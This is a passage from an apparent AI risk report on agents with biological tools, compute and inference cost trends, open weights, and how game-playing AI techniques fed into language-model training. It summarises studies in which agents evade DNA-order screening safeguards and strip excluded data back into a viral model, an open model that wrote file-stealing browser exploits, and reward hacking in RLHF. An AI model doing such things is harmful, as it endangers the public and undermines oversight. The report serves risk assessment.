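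None of these measurements would show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. Tadepalli points out that progress in other fields may depend on data that a laboratory cannot generate on its own computers. To test this, evaluators would need to track performance on work without clear answers, such as negotiating or managing a long project, as well as on programming and mathematics, where models improve fastest.

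## General models in biology, alone and with narrow tools

AI systems get slower feedback in biology than in programming, because an experiment can take days and somebody has to handle the samples. But much of modern biology happens on computers, including all work with biological tools, and general agents are well suited to that part.

Most biological tools are hard to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, a user often has to know which tool suits the task, type commands, prepare inputs, write scripts, interpret technical results and link several tools. A beginner could get stuck at any of these steps, but an agent that writes and runs code can help with all of them.

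An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of designing a working protein without a specialised tool, and a 50% chance with one that runs properly. The beginner has a 2% chance of getting the tool to run alone, and a 70% chance with an agent's help. Suppose also that the agent knows nothing useful about protein design.

| What the beginner has | Chance of a working design |
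|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Agent only | 5% |
| Tool only | 5.9% |
| Agent and tool | 36.5% |

Using the agent and the tool together makes success seven times as likely, but an evaluator who tested them separately would conclude that neither made much difference.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The forum's brief, published in July 2026, argues that agents and biological tools may together create risks that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. It describes two routes, which match the earlier distinction between lowering the barrier and raising the ceiling. An agent lowers the barrier when it helps people use existing abilities, so it can add risk without advancing biology. It raises the ceiling when it helps experts search more designs or combine several tools into a process that would otherwise be impractical.

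The Frontier Model Forum worries mainly about tools that help people design or improve biological material or plan experiments, and much less about those that only classify data or check its quality. It also doubts that safeguards built into individual tools will be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. Its brief draws on conversations with experts and does not estimate the size of either effect, so its argument depends on how well agents can use the tools.

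### RAND's tests of tool use

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report from June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested agents based on seven language models. They wrote 61 questions about which tool to use and asked each one both as multiple choice, with 53 options, and as an open question. Many models scored about 80% when the question described a tool's function, but most scores were roughly between 30% and 70% when it described a biological goal that carried some risk. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder.

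The team also asked the agents to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as priorities. One predicts which mutations might help a virus evade immunity, and the other designs proteins. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a basic task. Agents that agreed to try often succeeded, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake, which Lee and colleagues think a careful user could often have corrected. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so an expert user might not always get better results than a beginner.

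These results show that agents can supply part of an operator's expertise. They do not measure uplift, because no people attempted the same tasks with or without an agent. The researchers had also installed the software in advance, and nobody made the designs in a laboratory.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most tasks involving viral proteins, or their developers' filters blocked the requests. Models with public weights refused much less often, and on a harmless protein they performed about as well as the best private models. Refusals by one company's model therefore give limited protection if an equally useful model will do the work.

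### Agents that modify tools

Agents can also modify biological tools or help build new ones, as Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argued in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, April 2026). Biosecurity researchers used to divide the field into language models, which help beginners, and biological tools, which help experts. An agent that can use, modify and build the tools does not fit this division.

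In a small case study in the essay, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat the earlier retraining of Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had left out of the original training data. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model became clearly better at predicting the viral sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant.

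Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk, because other public models already perform better at some of the tasks most relevant to misuse. The study had only one participant, who already knew how to train AI models and could use code that the earlier researchers had lacked, so it is weak evidence about what a complete beginner could do. It is better evidence that leaving data out of training is a fragile safeguard once a model's weights are public.

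Building a powerful new tool may be harder because it needs good data. The essay estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware, whereas the data behind it cost about $12 billion to produce. Cheaper programming does not reduce the cost of producing data, but someone copying AlphaFold 2 does not have to pay that cost because the data are already public. A shortage of data is an obstacle only for abilities that depend on measurements nobody has made or released.

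### Agents compared with experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human experts on three tasks: planning pieces of DNA for assembly, getting around a safeguard on DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The researchers tested eight models ten times on each task. Three models refused the safeguard task every time, but otherwise every agent did better than the median expert on every task.

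The experts scored an average of 0.33 out of 1 on the planning task, 0.22 on the safeguard task and 0.20 on the robot task. At least one model scored perfectly on the planning task, and two did on the robot task. Models did worst on the safeguard task, which has no published procedure to follow.

The human scores are a rather low bar. Participants had relevant biology training and at least two years of Python experience, but they could not use AI and had at most five hours per task. They spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, close to the maximum, so many probably needed longer. The results still matter for misuse, because someone without these skills could use AI to get in minutes what a qualified person may fail to produce in five hours.

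Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote code that the robot used to assemble harmless DNA correctly in all three experiments. A person described the equipment to the model and passed back error messages. So an agent that controls a machine can sometimes make up for a user's lack of manual skill, but only if the user has access to the machine. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary by SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, concludes that AI is widening access to some technical steps but does not yet automate the whole process.

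### The laboratory trial

Language models help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Chan and colleagues report that in a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as those with only the internet. Older studies had found much less benefit. A 2024 RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models, but the models it tested are now far out of date.

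The main laboratory evidence is the randomised trial whose results Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that simulated parts of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

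The trial found no statistically significant overall uplift. Four of the 77 people in the language-model group completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (P = 0.759). But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had assumed. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group succeeded.

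If language models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a small disadvantage, no effect or a substantial benefit, but make a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely, at least for those models and participants.

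The trial also left out several obstacles that an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. But the trial tested general language models, not agents connected to specialised tools. The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not quickly make most beginners competent, though it is only weak evidence about the combination of general models and specialised tools that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

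### What newer models change

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It examined one task in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which puts the success rate at the practical stage at 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

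That 41% may be too high for the rest of the group, because people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways too. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher, though hardly anyone completed all the core tasks.

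Newer models still have weaknesses in planning. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the scientists should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint showed that the models had the relevant knowledge, so their difficulty was recognising what mattered. For now, agents may be more useful to people who already understand the work, because an expert could supply such a hint and a beginner usually couldn't.

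Only another laboratory trial can show how much all this has changed beginners' prospects. Studies of written plans are easier to run but can't answer that question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a small planning study in which the company's new model helped beginners less than an existing model did. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

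### A tool can become more dangerous without changing

If agents can operate biological tools, a tool's danger depends partly on which agents exist. A program that only a few hundred specialists could run in 2024 may be usable by many more people in 2026, even if its code hasn't changed. In the formula for expected loss, a better agent raises the number of capable attackers and their chance of success, while the tool determines much of the harm they could do. A rating in the Global Risk Index can therefore go out of date even when the tool's capabilities, maturity and availability stay the same.

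*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but did not cross the company's threshold for helping experts pursue new ones. The release of a better design tool could make that judgement obsolete even if the model stayed the same.

Evaluators can't test every combination of model and tool. Pairing the index's 57 tools with the seven models in RAND's study would give 399 pairs, even without combining tools. A sensible shortcut would be to test each new agent with the few most worrying tools and reassess those tools whenever agents improve markedly. This matters most for open tools, because developers can't recall them.

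The combination also matters for experts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Such users may already have the laboratory skills that most participants in the 2025 trial lacked, so faster design work could help them more.

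General models may eventually do some of the narrow tools' work themselves. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next part of little-studied proteins better than every open protein model in the comparison. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that general models' success on a related task, predicting a protein's structure, comes from remembered data. That would limit what they can do with unfamiliar proteins, but recall may be enough for an attacker who wants to reproduce something already known.

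## Infrastructure: chips, inference capacity, agent software and open weights

A biological tool can become more dangerous without being changed, when better agents learn to run it. Cheaper computing can make every AI system more dangerous at once. Cheaper chips let more people use an existing ability, and let each of them try more often and spend more computation on each attempt. If the ability is dangerous, these changes raise N, a and p in the formula for expected loss.

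### Chips and data centres

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

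These figures cover new chips, but the number of agents that can run at once depends on all the chips in use. That total rises even when sales level off, because old chips keep working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. Inference capacity, meaning the capacity to run trained models, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the chips' capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

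Memory explains much of the difference. A language model writes its output in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about everything the model has read and written so far. An agent that has worked for hours has accumulated a lot of this data, and the chip's arithmetic circuits can spend much of their time waiting for it. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that long sessions strain the fast memory attached to the chip, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory. Companies also split large models across many chips, which then have to exchange results.

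*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore uses an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The faster growth on this index implies that newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. The 4.6-fold figure won't apply equally to every agent, because the balance between arithmetic and memory varies widely with the model and the task (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026).

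Li also estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using the strongest models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Because agents can run around the clock, those using the strongest models would supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The calculation starts from projected shipments of fast memory, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make (Li and Bye 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Delays in building data centres could postpone this capacity.

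A criminal who wanted to run 1,000 agents would need about 0.003% of the world's chip capacity, even by the lowest estimate. The total supply of chips therefore barely limits an ordinary attacker, who is more likely to run short of money or lack access to a good enough model. The total matters more for loss of control, because people can hand over most of their work and decisions to AI only if there are enough chips to run it.

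### How money buys ability

Users can get better results from the same model by paying for more test-time compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, describes how the accuracy of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, rose by about the same number of points on a mathematics competition with each tenfold increase in computation. If a model solved 40% of problems for $1 each and 50% for $10, the same trend would give 60% for $100. Because the price rises so quickly, only rich users can afford large improvements.

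Inference computation can partly replace training computation. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates that a developer who cuts training computation to a tenth needs about 25 times as much inference to get the same result. But models with more training still do better at any given budget and gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, so an attacker can't count on turning a weak model into a strong one by running more inference.

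Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, argued in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single test scores hide these effects. He proposed that evaluators plot performance against computation and that companies' safety policies account for users who spend heavily on it.

Testers may spend far less than attackers could. AISI describes hacking tests by the company Irregular in which an average run cost under $1 on the easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the others and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. A government that badly wanted to get into one network could spend $10 million, about 100,000 times the highest of those averages. That is five tenfold increases in spending. If each one added five percentage points to the success rate, an ability that worked 10% of the time in the test would work 35% of the time for the government.

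Budgets for each run stay small because testers have to repeat many tasks many times. A set of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $500,000 at $100 a run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work by Perlitz and colleagues (2024) that cut the computation for one set of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. A ranking is good enough for choosing a model to buy, but a safety tester needs to know the most a model can do, which a ranking doesn't measure.

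AISI has since run leading models with large budgets on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. It found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what the models can do. On Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, both GPT-6 models' median runs cost well over $100, so a $100 limit would have stopped at least half of each model's successful runs before they finished.

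A sensible compromise is to test at $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 and extrapolate from the results. Extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes, since the curve may flatten, but it is better than treating the result at $100 as the limit of the model's ability.

### From $1 million to $100

An ability that only a government can afford today may not stay expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year on tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, a version of o3 could answer 75% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

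The price of an ability falls fastest soon after the ability first appears, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is about 4.7-fold a year. The table shows how the price of a hypothetical dangerous task, costing $1 million in computation today, would fall at the average rate and at the slower one.

| Years from now | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
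|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $77,000 | $213,000 |
| 2 | $5,900 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $460 | $9,600 |
| 4 | $35 | $2,000 |

The cost falls to $100 after about 3.6 years at the average rate and after about six years at the slower one. Over that time, those able to pay expand from only governments and a few large criminal groups to almost anyone with a bank card.

Lower prices also help the original attackers. At the average rate of price decline, a group with $1 million could afford one attempt now or 169 attempts two years from now. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the group's chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 1% to 82%.

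The example probably overstates how fast real attacks will get cheaper. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering questions with short answers, whereas an attack can take days and may involve costs other than computation. They also warn against treating their numbers as exact. Part of the fall in prices may come from companies cutting their profit margins, which can't continue forever. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which might make the strongest models more expensive to use.

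The newest abilities also tend to be expensive to use because harder tasks often require more steps, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains. There may therefore be a period when few people can afford a new ability. Governments could use that time to prepare, if someone has spent enough on testing to discover the ability.

### Agent software and training methods

Agent software can make a model more capable without changing its weights. For example, a program that catches and repairs mistakes lets the model finish much longer tasks. In the persuasion study published in *Science*, even written instructions made models up to 27% more persuasive.

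Extra training can also be quick, as Lukosiute showed by retraining Evo 2 over a weekend. New agent software can spread quickly because anyone can copy the code and use it with much older models. A safety test from last year may therefore understate what the same model can do with this year's software.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Comparing how fast the price of results falls with how fast chip performance per dollar rises gives a rough estimate of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the cost of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year and chips account for a factor of 1.49, everything else accounts for a factor of about 8.7. For abilities that are already two years old, the same calculation gives a factor of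 about 3.2.

Both numbers are probably too high as estimates of algorithmic progress. They include any cuts in profit margins and gains from using chips more fully, and a measure based on arithmetic may miss improvements in memory. They also concern the cost of running models, so they aren't directly comparable with the older figure of 2.5-fold a year for image recognition that Aguirre cites.

Even if chips stopped improving, the cost of a fixed ability would fall about 33-fold in three years if everything else kept improving at 3.2-fold a year. Governments would find this hard to prevent, because the improvements are ideas and code, which spread much more easily than hardware.

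### Open weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor requests for misuse, block dangerous ones, close accounts and withdraw the model. It loses all these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can make more copies, so undoing the release would require finding and deleting every copy, including those on offline machines. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

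A released model can become more dangerous with age, because its users benefit from better chips and agent software and can connect it to biological tools that didn't exist at its release. Its running costs fall more slowly than the 13-fold yearly rate, since much of that fall comes from newer models that do the same job with less computation.

The best open models are a few months behind the best private ones. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* put the gap at four months since January 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. For hacking, the October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months. The leading open model for hacking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two figures come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that the gap is growing.

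GLM-5.3 can already carry out serious attacks. When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can study the change to find the flaw, then exploit it on computers that haven't yet received the update. This used to take much time and skill. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 did it without human help for six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, at about $1,000 per version. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker.

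Epoch AI ran the experiment on isolated machines, and the model failed against another browser, Chrome. Stealing files is also far from catastrophic. The experiment still shows that keeping the strongest hacking models private doesn't keep dangerous hacking abilities private for long. If the gap stays at about half a year, restricted access gives a browser maker useful time to find and fix flaws, but it gives much less protection to a power company that needs two years to replace its equipment.

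There was little sign of wider harm by early autumn. *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September, and a survey of individuals would probably miss an intrusion at a power company.

### Defence and the control of chips

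Defenders use the same infrastructure. A browser maker could run GLM-5.3 on its own code before release, or shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Defenders can also often outspend attackers. Anthropic committed to providing up to $100 million in free use of its models for finding software flaws, enough to pay for the Firefox attack 100,000 times.

Who gains more from cheaper computing depends on what each side lacks. An attacker who has a target but no skilled hackers gains a lot from a cheap agent. A hospital that already knows about its software flaws but has nobody to install the updates gains little from finding more flaws. In biology, cheaper computing could speed up vaccine design but wouldn't by itself build the factory to make the vaccine. Cheaper computing will help defenders most if they also spend money on slow steps such as installing updates and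 building factories.

Governments can control chips much more easily than software or weights. The largest data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, and a site that uses a gigawatt of electricity takes about two years to build. Such sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a few governments have authority over most of it.

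People can still evade the rules on chips. Stewart reports that between April 2024 and June 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. The gap fits the pattern of known smuggling cases but doesn't prove smuggling. The leading AI companies also use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so rules that covered only them would leave out most of the chips.

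Chip controls work best against projects that need many chips, such as training a new leading model or running millions of agents. They can delay a dangerous ability or keep it expensive for longer. They can do little about a $1,000 attack that uses an already public model, because the attacker can rent the few chips required from an ordinary cloud company.

### Can a general input be risky?

Chips might seem too general an input to list as a cause of catastrophic risk, just as nobody lists power stations as a cause of terrorism, although every attacker uses electricity. Listing chips could also count the same harm twice, once under the hacking agent used in an attack and again under the chip that ran it. The attack needed both, so their separate contributions don't add up to the total risk.

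The comparison with electricity fails because a large fall in the price of computing can give thousands more people access to a dangerous ability, while one more power station barely changes what a terrorist can do. It is reasonable to call that fall in price risky if it raises expected loss above what it would otherwise have been. Whether it does will vary from year to year, depending on which abilities exist and how good the defences are.

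The amount of computing power and its rate of growth both affect the risk. Slower growth gives society more time to adapt. If defenders need four years to prepare for the $1 million ability in the example, they will be unready if its price falls to $100 in 3.6 years, but ready if the fall takes six years. Even after a slow fall, though, more people can afford an attack that costs $100, and for some attacks there may be no good defence however long people have to prepare.

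A new chip's effect on catastrophic risk is almost impossible to calculate, because the chip slightly changes the cost of thousands of uses, most of them harmless or beneficial. The effect of an open-weight release is much easier to judge. Before release, evaluators can test the model itself, remove its safeguards as an attacker would, and spend enough to find out what people could do with it cheaply a few years later.

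## What passed from game-playing and scientific AI into general models

A Go program can only play Go, but developers can use the work behind it in systems that do far more. Spillover occurs when a technique, skill or resource first developed for a narrow system is used in a general one. If spillover is extensive, a harmless program can add to catastrophic risk indirectly, by helping someone build a dangerous system later. Developers train today's agents partly by reinforcement learning, which game researchers did much to develop, but it is harder to say how much the work on games contributed to those agents.

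### Algorithms, skills and people

Algorithms are the easiest contribution to trace because they are written procedures. Papers and code show whether a language model's developers used an algorithm that game researchers had published. To learn whether the algorithm improved the model, the developers have to train a similar model without it and compare the two.

A trained skill is an ability stored in a network's weights. It would transfer if, for example, practice at chess made a model better at planning an experiment. The history of AI offers little evidence on whether this happens, because developers train language models mainly on text and do not start from AlphaGo's weights. Testing it requires controlled experiments that train otherwise identical models with and without games.

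People also carry experience from one project to the next, and a success can bring them the money or confidence to try something bigger. The evidence for this comes from author lists, the dates of funding decisions and participants' memories. Dates can rule out some explanations. According to Fortune, Google bought DeepMind in about 2014 for about $500 million. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so that win can't explain the sale, although DeepMind's earlier work on video games might. Memories are weaker evidence because people tend to notice how their own past work led to later successes.

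Two AI systems can share a technique without one having got it from the other. AlphaGo and ChatGPT both use large neural networks, but so did earlier image-recognition programs, and both could have taken the idea from those. Even when a language model uses an algorithm from game research, its developers might otherwise have found it in robotics or invented it themselves. The game research would then have saved them time, which could be anything from weeks to many years.

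### From Atari to chatbots

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by showing people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asking which they preferred. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the system to earn more of the predicted reward. In the usual version, the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂ and predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)). If the first clip's reward is higher by 2, that probability is 88%.

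The method taught a system to play Atari video games and to move simulated robots without access to the score. People judged less than 1% of its interactions and could teach it new behaviour with about an hour of their time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by expert players. In seven of nine games, the resulting system beat one that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two it became better than people. The paper also reports cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted.

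To use the method on a chatbot, developers replace the two clips with two answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the traditional recipe: train the model on good human-written examples, train a reward model on people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. The problem of reward hacking also carried over to chatbots. In its last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

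An algorithm almost certainly passed from games to chatbots here. So did some of the people, including Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both Atari papers and now runs Anthropic. Whether chatbots needed the games is less clear. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to communicate complex goals to systems that act in the real world. Atari was a convenient test because each game has a score that researchers can hide from the system and later use to check the result. Simulated robots offer much the same advantage, so the games probably sped up the work but weren't necessary for it.

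### Rewarding correct answers

Policy-gradient methods also passed from games to language models. A policy is a network that gives each possible action a probability, and these methods raise the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. An action can be a joystick movement or the next token in a text, so the same mathematics works for both. In 2017, John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI tested one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on Atari games and simulated robots. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, because a large change based on a few lucky results could ruin the policy. It later became a common way to train language models.

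DeepSeek used a simpler variant of PPO that compares a model's answers with one another. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

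This training raised an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, with no human-written reasoning to copy. The model was otherwise unchanged, so the comparison is strong evidence that reinforcement learning caused the gain. It is weaker evidence that game-playing research was important, because policy-gradient methods are older than the Atari work.

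The method also needed a good language model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on two smaller models and got no meaningful improvement, though a small model already specialised in mathematics did improve. An algorithm from game research could therefore be public for years and do little for general systems until researchers in another field had built good enough language models.

### Thinking before acting

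Noam Brown, who built programs for poker and other games before working on OpenAI's reasoning models, describes the connection between the two in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In poker, the card game Hanabi and the strategy game Diplomacy, Brown found that letting a program think before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Language models in late 2021 answered immediately, so Brown thought they needed a general way to reason, and expected that finding one would take a long time.

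Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, agreed that something was missing but thought the problem might not be so hard. Brown didn't know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning. Many researchers there hoped it would help models learn more from limited data, and test-time compute was not their main interest. Brown found the results conclusive by about October or November 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

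By this account, games gave Brown a good reason to expect that thinking time would help language models, which may have made OpenAI more confident. But the company's work began without Brown and partly for another reason, so saying that o1 came from poker would overstate the connection. Brown also thinks GPT-2-era language models would have gained almost nothing from extra thinking.

The poker algorithms themselves did not transfer. They track every hand an opponent might hold, and two-player Texas hold'em has only 1,326. In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, so the number of possible arrangements approaches 40 factorial, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to track. Brown doubts that extending these techniques would ever have made a language model superhuman at programming.

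Self-play has also been hard to carry over to general models. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it converges to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no opponent, and Brown expects the same kind of self-play there to produce very odd behaviour.

Brown's interview also includes an example of confidence spreading. A researcher who left OpenAI for a rival company before o1's release had thought colleagues were making too much of the reasoning work. After the release, the rival refocused its whole research agenda on reasoning. This example involves two developers of general models, but AlphaGo's victory, which over 200 million people watched, could well have had a similar effect on the field.

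### Why tree search failed and where it later worked

AlphaGo's search method is more clearly a product of game research. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, so early programs examined only a few likely moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces how researchers found another way to judge a position, by playing many partly random games from it and seeing who won. In 2006, they combined these games with a growing tree of possible moves to create Monte Carlo tree search, which was a breakthrough.

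A tree search has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has barely tried. A common rule adds a bonus of √(ln N ÷ n) to each move's average result, where N is the number of tries from that position and n is the number of tries of that move. If one move averages 0.6 over 100 tries and another averages 0.5 over four, their scores with the bonus are 0.82 and 1.58, so the search tries the second one next. AlphaGo made the search far more efficient by adding trained networks that suggested good moves and estimated who was winning.

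DeepSeek tried to do the same with language. Its researchers had a model divide answers into reasoning steps and used tree search to find solutions, guided by a value model that estimates how promising a partial answer is. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, hoping both would improve with each round.

The number of possible texts was a serious problem for search. There are about 6 × 10¹² possible sequences of five moves from an empty Go board, compared with 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Most of the token sequences are nonsense, so these numbers exaggerate the difference, but an answer can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar answers.

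Judging partial answers was just as difficult. The value model guides every step, so its mistakes affect all later steps. In Go, the value network can learn from the winner of each finished game, and the position shows what matters for the rest of the game. A partial proof, however, can look excellent even if it can't be completed. DeepSeek could not train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the system, though tree search could improve answers when given a value model that was already trained.

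Developers can score partial answers without a value model by completing each one many times and counting the successes, but this is expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single such search tree used up to 20 million tokens, costing about $100. The search also backtracked repeatedly, sometimes from steps with a score as high as 1.0.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make tree search useful during training. The program checks finished answers automatically and passes the result back to the steps that led there, giving later steps more weight, so it needs no trained value model. It also compares unfinished branches across the whole tree to decide where to continue. If every answer is wrong, it trains the model against the one it was most confident in. To save computation, it runs the full search only on problems the model usually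 fails.

The resulting small model averaged 62.95% on several mathematics tests, a record for its size. The method used less than a fifth of the chip time of simply training for longer. So DeepSeek's failure came more from its particular design than from any basic conflict between tree search and language. But Wu and colleagues worked only with a small model and problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek's much larger model became good at mathematics without tree search, so the method may save a lot of computation without being necessary.

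### AlphaProof, AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve

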